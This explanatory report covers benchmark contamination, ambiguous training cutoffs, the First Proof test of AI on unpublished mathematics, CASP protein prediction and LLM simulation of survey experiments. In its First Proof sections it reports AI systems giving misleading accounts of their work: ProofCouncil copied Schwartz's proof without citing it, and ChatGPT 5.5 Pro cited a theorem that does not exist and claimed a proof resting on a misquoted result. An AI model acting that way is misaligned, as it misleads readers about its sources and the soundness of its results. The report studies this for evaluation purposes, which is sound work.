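# Testing AI models on unpublished, withheld and future material

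## What is contamination, and what would rule it out?

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. This writing is its training data, and much of it comes from the public web. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing, or almost nothing, entered that data. To measure what a model can do, researchers usually give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as exam problems or software bugs to fix. The model's score is the share it gets right.

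Most benchmarks are on the public web, so a model may have been trained on their questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. A contaminated score reflects both ability and recall, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much comes from each. One remedy is to ask about things that could not have been in the data, such as an unpublished theorem or the result of a future election.

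### Five ways to inflate a score

In the simplest case of contamination, a model has seen both the test questions and their answers in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to 20% of them. It gets all the memorised questions right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. In general, a model with true ability p and a memorised share m scores m + (1 − m)p, which overstates p by m(1 − p). The error is smaller for better models, so the same memorised share would add only one point, instead of eight, to a true score of 95%. The formula assumes that the memorised questions are a fair sample of the test. If the model could have solved all of them anyway, its score would stay at 60%, and if it could have solved none of them, its score would rise to 80%.

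Seeing a question without its answer helps a model less than seeing both, at least directly. But a developer who has the question can get an answer elsewhere and train on that. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write out reasoning for benchmark questions and then training a smaller model on the results.

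The researchers mainly studied a third route, through close relatives of the test question. A relative is a training item in different words whose solution also solves the test item. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, and found relatives for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the site CodeForces. Then they trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which was not used in this training. It did not rise on a related control test, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores near chance on that test anyway. When the training data had only 4 relatives per 10,000 items, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen MuSR questions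 still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no relatives of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's original training data, so this result shows how much that exposure can raise scores, not how much it raised any published score.

A model with a search engine can also find the answer during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested web-browsing models on six medical benchmarks. The oldest kind of material was exam questions that revision sites had copied many times. In one set of these, MedMCQA, the model they studied most closely opened a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% where its searches found benchmark-related sites but no leaked question or answer. Because this 13-point gap applies to only about a quarter of the questions, it adds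 about 3 points to the overall score. The largest inflation they report is 4%. Accuracy was lower, at 62%, when the model found pages with the question but no answer, perhaps because models search for longer on hard questions.

The fifth way does not require any test item to be in the training data. A developer can commission or generate practice questions in the style of a benchmark, or train many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Choosing a version by its score does not meet the definition of contamination, and a search of the training data would not reveal it, but the score is misleading in the same way.

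### Evidence from arithmetic and from programming

In 2024 the data company Scale AI tried to measure the inflation by building a new version of GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write new problems to match the original, without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team threw out problems where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this check and later ones, and became GSM1k.

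The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues showed sets of four old problems and one new one to 19 people, who picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.36 new problems in fifteen minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. If anything, the new set was slightly easier, so a model that did worse on it had probably learned something from the old set.

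Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models had learned enough arithmetic for leaked questions not to matter. Strong models also have less to gain from memorized answers, since a model that can solve 95% of a test without them can gain at most five points. The weaker models could still solve many problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

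Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the drops by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k. Models that were more likely to do so tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. There was also little sign that one of the models with the largest drops, which its developers had tuned for mathematics with synthetic data, had seen the questions. The team suspects that training data resembling the benchmark contributed to the drops, as did choosing model versions by benchmark score (the fifth route).

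The second case, SWE-bench Verified, is more recent and has harder tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems, each a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

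One reason was faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior exposure to the benchmark would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other reason was evidence that models had memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A solution to one of them could pass only if it used a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue report did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every problem, over 15 turns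 each. All three reproduced fixes or details of the task text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model is more likely to pass a hidden test that requires an unguessable name through recall than through skill. OpenAI has strong evidence that the models had already been exposed to these problems. It gave GPT-5 the correct fixes, so GPT-5's questions might have included hints, but another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI did not estimate how much of any score came from memory.

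OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found rarer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Searching the training data would settle some of these questions, but for most leading models only the developer can do it. *Dated Data* (2024) notes that many developers keep the data private for competitive reasons. European Union law requires them to publish a summary of the training content but not the data itself, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

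The summaries are too general to show whether a particular question was in the training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists among its sources GitHub and Hugging Face, where researchers commonly post benchmarks. OpenAI is no more specific about GPT-6 Astra, whose audio data it puts at more than a million hours. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading such summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies it to a growing list. The lab had found 80 summaries, but none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. It gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

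Even open training data leaves doubt about contamination. The Olmo 3 team had filtered its data for benchmark questions in the usual way, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test questions in it word for word. The team has since corrected this. Relatives of test questions are harder to catch, because the usual filters match strings of text. The best single filter Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 6.5% of the relatives they had found.

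### Material that could not have been in the data

The alternative is to pick questions whose answers could not have reached the model. The answer may be secret, as in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they had solved without publishing the solutions. It may not exist yet, as with next month's inflation figure. It may be unknown, as with an unsolved problem in mathematics. Or it may have appeared after the model's training cutoff, which helps only if the model cannot search for it during the test.

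All four guard against memorised answers, but none rules out that a model has seen closely related material. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, a model repeats a solution from the literature, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in a way that can count as research. An open problem rules out repeating a known solution. It may still be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked, and experts can need time to see whether a solution contains a new idea.

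A program can also write new questions for each test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) does this for 44 kinds of task, each with more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible questions. A model is very unlikely to have memorised any given question, but it may well have been trained on the same kind of task.

| Material | Who knows the answer at the time of the test | When the answer becomes public | How long the test stays usable |
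|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished research | The researchers | When they release it, often on a set date | Until release |
| Embargoed experimental results | The experimenters | On publication | Until publication |
| Future events | Nobody | When the event happens | Until then; each question serves once |
| New contests and papers | The setters or authors, soon everyone | Within hours or days, or already | Days for a model that can search; otherwise until newer models train on it |
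| Private problem sets | The owner | Never, or on a date the owner sets | Years, if nothing leaks and models do not reach full marks |
| Unsolved problems | Nobody | When someone solves them | Until then, possibly decades |
| Computer-generated problems | The generating program | With each test, if at all | Indefinitely, with growing risk of practice on the type |

### How exact is a training cutoff?

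Tests on new contests and papers depend on the model's training cutoff, as do many forecasting tests. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's knowledge goes stale. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that these dates don't guarantee to testers that the model has seen nothing later.

"Cutoff" has more than one meaning even within a single company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and gives February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. A tester who relied on the first date would treat five months of possible training material as clean. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as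 both dates for that model, but in its summary for the European Union, Anthropic states that it collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, the month of release. Both may be true if the later data was added late in training, but Anthropic does not explain the difference.

Any model may have learned about events after its stated cutoff, because that date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then train the model on newer material, such as users' preferences between answers. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before each conversation, can also contain news. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Claude's system prompt mentioned the American presidential inauguration of January 2025, which took place two months after that model's cutoff. They advise testers to leave a margin of a few months after the stated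 cutoff or to use the release date instead, which is a firm upper limit as long as nobody updates the system prompt.

Asking a model when its training data ends is not a reliable way to find out. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models and looked for the dates at which accuracy fell. The accuracy of xAI's Grok-4 fell in late 2024, in line with xAI's stated cutoff, but the model itself gave November 2023 as its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost most of its accuracy after September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024. According to *Dated Data*, one cause of such early declines is that new copies of the web contain a lot of old text.

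These measurements err towards dates that are too early for a tester's purposes. They show when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but a tester needs the date of the latest material in the training data. A model with patchy knowledge of 2024 may still have memorised one widely copied exam from that year.

Testers still use published cutoffs. The research group Epoch AI (2026) runs FrontierMath Erdős, whose 68 problems were all open in August 2026, and lists 17 of them as solved since. It says that, as of 29 October, no model it had evaluated had a published cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the 17 were solved. Anthropic gives that same month for all four of its current models. The shortest gap between a cutoff and a solution is therefore about two months, no longer than the gap between Anthropic's two dates for Opus 5.

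## How are models tested on unpublished mathematics, and how do they do?

Mathematicians often finish a proof months before they publish it. First Proof, which research mathematicians run, tests models on problems whose proofs are finished but not yet published. It released three batches of ten problems in 2026. Nobody formally graded the answers to the February batch. The best system solved six problems in the June batch and nine in the October batch.

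### The February trial

The February problems came from the research of eleven mathematicians, who had a proof of at most five pages for each. They published the questions, kept the answers encrypted for about a week and invited anyone to try any AI system. Participants then compared solutions on a message board.

The organisers had first tried the problems on public models, including ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models offered proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct, according to The Sociable. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents the human proofs and comments on the best machine attempts. AI companies' unreleased systems did far better than their public ones, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

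Those results were hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that people chose the best of a few attempts at some problems, and that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much a model had done alone. Some of the material had also leaked. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Terence Tao's more general complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often leave out the cost and the human help. The organisers designed a test for June that would record all of this.

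### The June protocol

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians from March to May for problems that had come up in their own research and needed some non-standard insight. Each problem had to have a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. The page limit lets referees check dozens of solutions in a few days, but excludes results that need a long argument.

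A question typed into a chatbot may end up in the training data of a later model. Contributors therefore agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider promised not to store what it received (zero data retention). They also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September.

Before the test, each contributor wrote what the organisers call a pre-registered statement. In it, contributors explained what was new in their proof, outlined how it worked and described how hard the problem was, for example how long it had taken to solve. The statement records their opinion before anyone has seen a machine's solution, so they can't decide afterwards that the problem was routine.

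The contributors then tried their problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute time limit. The organisers wanted to confirm that models could understand each problem and that neither a standard method nor a nearby published proof would solve it. One contributor, the mathematician Gilbert, says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates. The organisers dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a paper from which it followed quickly. In this screening, the models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test, so these were harder for AI than an unscreened set would have been. The screening did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers later tested, because it was not available with zero data retention.

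Gilbert adds that the screening models had no web access and invented references. Participants still had the impression that proofs were more likely to be correct without web access. A human expert also refereed each contributor's own proof, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

Each team had to submit a harness, a program that sends the problem to one or more models, often many times, and checks or combines their responses. The harness could call only models available to the public on 28 May, which excluded Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The June scores therefore measure systems that a mathematician with enough money could have used at the time, and the companies may have had better ones.

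The organisers ran every system themselves, each on a new rented machine. Each system received all ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return ten solutions of up to 12 pages, with no further human input. It could call models and fetch papers over the internet. The models could generate any amount of text, but the system had to log how much. The organisers later published the logs and code.

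Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They saw the solutions under random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three of them reported on each solution. They had four categories to choose from:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
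- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

When a referee was unsure whether an error was minor or major, the organisers counted it as minor if a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix it without review. A correct and comprehensible proof was rated "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board then settled on one verdict for each solution, and the top two categories counted as a pass.

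### June scores and costs

The four systems produced 39 solutions. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system's solution passed. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4.

| System | Team | Main model | Passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
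| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Three of the systems used the same model, so the table also gives some idea of what a harness adds. UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the plain model failed. Momus's score may be too low, because a technical fault corrupted at least four of its calls.

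The harness in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) has one copy of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro write a proof and another criticise it, in repeated rounds. The writer can consult a "council" of models from three companies or ask another program to do computations. The harness wipes the critic's memory every three rounds, and a proof counts as finished only when a critic with no memory of earlier drafts accepts it. On Problem 10, the long-running critic accepted seven drafts and the fresh critic rejected every one. The referees agreed that the final version was incomplete. But the critics were not reliable. On Problem 8 a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected, and on Problem 3 the critic turned down every draft of a solution that the referees passed.

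Referees read and passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions, and both Abouzaid and colleagues and Schmitt and colleagues report that number. Scientific American instead gives "six or seven", and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and attributes the ranges to a murky pass mark. Problem 6 explains them better. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because OpenAI's service kept producing errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer came from a separate retry, and the referees found it essentially flawless. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have done as well. The scores are six and four without Problem 6, or seven and five if it is counted and ProofCouncil is given the benefit of the doubt. The organisers seem to have used the higher pair in October, when they said that both had improved by two problems to reach nine and seven.

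### October and the penalty for wrong answers

The June rules treated a rejected solution the same as a missing one, so a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. But a bad proof wastes the time of whoever has to read it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of Problem 5 that depended on a misquoted theorem. According to one referee, the theorem holds almost everywhere, not everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

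For October the organisers introduced negative marks, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. They also began allowing human proofs of up to 12 pages and asking referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Correctness was scored from −1 to 1 (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A solution counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5, and a missing solution scored zero.

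Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1. A system whose proof has probability p of being correct can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from submitting it. This is above zero only if p is more than one half, so a system that can estimate p should hold back any proof that is more likely wrong than right.

The five systems got these numbers right:

| System | Main model | Correct |
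|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one prompt per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, supplied by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Only Siege is known to have abstained often. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Counting correct answers doesn't reward abstaining, because a blank and a wrong proof both add nothing. Ranking systems by total marks could produce a different order. If each right answer earned the full mark of 1 and each wrong answer the full penalty of −1, a system with three right, two wrong and five blank would total 1, while one with four right and six wrong would total −2.

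A harness did not always help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but got three fewer problems right than the model did alone. ProofCouncil got two more than the model alone, but it missed a problem on geodesic boundaries for which the model's own solution averaged 0.67. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its submitted solutions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. First Proof (2026) reported in its press release that reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The next batch, planned for January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

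Costs fell sharply for the two leading entrants. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 (about $210 per correct answer), and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36 (about $5 per correct answer). The rise in scores since June is harder to interpret because the problems, page limit and pass mark changed along with the models, and a gain of two problems out of ten is small.

Attribution was still a weakness. Referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. According to First Proof, this was substantially better than before. In June, missing citations had hidden how much one successful solution relied on a published proof.

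### An unpublished problem close to a published proof

Problem 2 in June was about the paper Möbius band, the loop you get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. A 1977 conjecture held that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to form one. Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof in 2025, after working on the problem on and off for about four years.

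For First Proof, Schwartz set a variant in which the strip is divided into triangles that can change shape, whereas paper bends but does not stretch. Each triangle has one edge on the border of the strip. When the band is formed, that edge must get shorter and the other two must get longer, and the band must not pass through itself. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, meaning that no band can be shorter but bands can come as close to it as you like.

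Schwartz chose the variant so that a system could not solve it just by citing his theorem, which does not cover triangles that change shape. The system would have to either invent a proof or find his paper, understand the argument and adapt it. He wrote in his pre-registered statement that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years.

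Little had to change in the argument for the lower limit. The strip has length β, and a straight segment that crosses it while shifting t units sideways has length √(1 + t²). The hard step is to prove that there are always two such segments, A and B, that lie in the same plane in the finished band, at right angles and without intersecting. Schwartz proves this with a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology.

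The rest is plane geometry. Cutting the band along A gives a trapezoid whose two border edges have lengths β + t and β − t. In the finished band, each border edge runs from one end of A to the other, so neither can be shorter than A. For the second edge this means

β − t ≥ √(1 + t²).

B is at least one unit long and points straight away from A. One of the border edges therefore has to travel from one end of A to the far tip of B and back to the other end of A. By Pythagoras, the shortest such path has length √(1 + t² + 4). If the edge of length β + t makes this trip, then

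β + t ≥ √(5 + t²).

So β is at least t + √(1 + t²), which grows as t grows, and at least √(5 + t²) − t, which shrinks. Both bounds equal √3 at t = 1/√3, so β is always at least √3. If the other border edge makes the trip, the same calculation works with −t in place of t.

In the variant, border edges get shorter and crossing segments like A and B get longer. This makes both inequalities in the proof easier to satisfy, because the true border lengths exceed those in the finished band, and the finished borders must still span the longer segments. Once A and B are known to exist for the new kind of band, Schwartz's calculation works.

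Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. UCLA's harness used the same labels and cited two older papers, but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him, but only as background to the other half of the problem, which asks for bands close to the limit. The organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper immediately if a human had submitted it. All three solutions passed because the rules did not allow a correct proof to fail for poor citation. ProofCouncil did show some originality, building its near-limit bands from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees. The fourth system, Momus, tried to apply Schwartz's theorem directly, a shortcut he had blocked, and failed.

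None of this was contamination, because the variant and its solution were unpublished and Schwartz's paper did not contain the answer in a form that a model could copy. But the secrecy of a problem does not show how much of the solution the model had to supply. The three passes on Problem 2 are good evidence that models can find a relevant proof and adapt it to a new setting, which is useful and which mathematicians do all the time. They are weak evidence that a model could have found the central idea if Schwartz had never published it.

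### Further from the literature

Problem 5 gives better evidence of originality. It concerns an equation for heat flowing along a rod, with random noise and an extra push that acts only when the temperature passes through zero. The question was whether the rod could settle into more than one long-run pattern of random behaviour. Three specialists had spent four to five weeks proving that it could not. They wrote that the push was too irregular for the classical methods, so they used newer ones that follow the long-run behaviour.

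ProofCouncil took a different approach. It used a recent tool called the stochastic sewing lemma to prove that the push has only a limited effect, then completed the proof with a classical argument. Its intermediate result was stronger than the authors' because it held after any finite time, not just in the long run. The authors had also used the sewing lemma, but in another way, so ProofCouncil's proof was a new combination of known techniques. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The other three systems failed, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own.

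All four systems failed on Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, which is about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing the area of any surface inside it. The task was to prove that if the first box is much thinner than the second, it must be large enough in one of two other ways. ProofCouncil spent $951 and found some of the ideas in Guth's solution, but not the most novel one, and it labelled its proof incomplete. UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem. Momus started from two inequalities that cannot be right, because doubling the size of both boxes multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper does not contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved.

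Problem 4 had not taken Guth especially long. Six of the pre-registered statements give a figure for the time needed, and it is a poor guide to how the systems did:

| June problem | Human time, as the contributors put it | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of Guth's working time | 0 |
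| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |
| 5, random heat flow | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 |

Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians months of serious effort, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof, but were not clearly harder than the rest.

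This fits Problems 2 and 4 well, but not Problem 10, which no system passed. Its contributors described their proof as an analogue of a published argument about groups, carried over to a more delicate kind of object, which sounds much like Problem 2. The difference seems to be how much adaptation was needed. Schwartz's inequalities carried over to the new setting almost unchanged, whereas the argument about groups needed new technical work at several points. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had a sound overall strategy for Problem 10 but cited a paper instead of proving the main technical result. So it matters both whether a similar proof exists and how much of it stops working in the new setting.

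First Proof estimates this distance in advance through screening and statements from each problem's author, but neither is exact. Screening shows only that certain models failed within half an hour, and the statements depend on how well the author knows the literature. One referee said that an expert who knew some recent papers could have solved Problem 1 in a few hours, though its contributors had needed days.

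The gap also shrinks as models improve. Jiang and colleagues at UCLA later ran a new system called Ansatz on the June problems and reported full solutions to nine, including Problems 4 and 10. Problem 4 alone took 281 million tokens. Ansatz had no web access, but the human solutions were already public, and a language model rather than a panel of referees decided which proofs to accept.

### Proving and posing

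First Proof tests only part of a mathematician's work. Research also involves choosing questions and developing definitions and conjectures, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in mathematics. In First Proof, a human has already done this, and the system receives a precise statement that has a proof of a few pages. Knowing that a short proof exists helps, since a researcher with a new conjecture doesn't know whether it is true or whether anyone can prove it soon.

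A test that gives models the definitions can leave out the original part of the research, as Problem 7 shows. It asks whether a certain shape, built from the ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can be shrunk to a point. The contributors wrote that the novelty was in the definition of the shape, and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. They spent two or three hours trying to prove one of these properties, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems, which had been given the definition, also found counterexamples.

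The organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, accept the objection. They write that finding interesting conjectures and the right concepts is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it, so they limit First Proof to proofs. Marking is part of the difficulty, because the value of a question may depend on what people do with it years later, whereas referees can check a proof line by line and reach the same verdict.

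Models may still be able to pose research questions. At the workshop where mathematicians prepared the June problems, a junior colleague of Gilbert's gave models several recent papers in his field and asked for follow-up questions. He found that one of the questions was at research level and that an answer would have made a paper.

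## Can unreleased experimental results test a model's predictions?

An experiment that is finished but unreleased can also serve as a test question. A tester describes the experiment to a model, asks it to predict the result, and compares the prediction with the measurement. Marking the answer does not require a panel of referees. Because the result already exists, the tester also does not have to wait for it, as they would with a question about next year's election.

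### Protein structures

The oldest test of this kind, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists usually know the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, before they know the shape, which they measure with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how experimenters tell the organisers about a structure before releasing it, the organisers publish the sequence, and teams submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they assess, then score the predictions blind.

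The secrecy lasts only a few months. For the 2026 round, CASP asked for structures that experimenters expected to make public before September and planned to release the sequences between late April and the end of July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams that include human experts usually get two weeks for each target, and fully automatic servers get 72 hours. A team may submit up to five models of each structure.

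The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the mean of the four percentages. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 83.75.

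In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known protein structures, in the CASP structure prediction contest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median score of the best prediction for each target rose above 90 out of 100 that year. It has barely risen since. They think that most predictions for single proteins now agree with experiment about as closely as the measurement error allows. In the 2024 round, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. Because the experimental structures contain errors, a model that predicted every protein's true structure might still not get a perfect score.

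Other targets are harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes (several chains bound together) to high accuracy. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already public. So CASP has the same limitation as First Proof, which is that something close to the secret answer may already be public.

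The 2026 round concentrated on these weak areas, including antibodies bound to their targets. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among the structures they predict. A first place does not show how close the predictions came to the measured structures, which matters most in a category where the best entries used to fail often.

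### Simulating a survey

Unlike AlphaFold, which was built for one task, a general language model has to work from a written description of the experiment. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with survey experiments. In these, they show randomly chosen people different messages and then ask them all the same question. If 52% of those who read one message support a policy, compared with 47% of those who read nothing, the message has an effect of 5 percentage points.

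Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans for their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer the survey questions as people of various backgrounds would after reading each message, rather than asking it what the researchers had found. They took the difference between the average answers as its prediction. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. The final version, published in Nature in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

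A correlation can be high even if every prediction is too large. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A researcher could use such predictions to choose the most promising of several messages, but not to decide how many people to recruit. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

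Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a similarly high correlation for a single large experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

### Comparing published with unpublished studies

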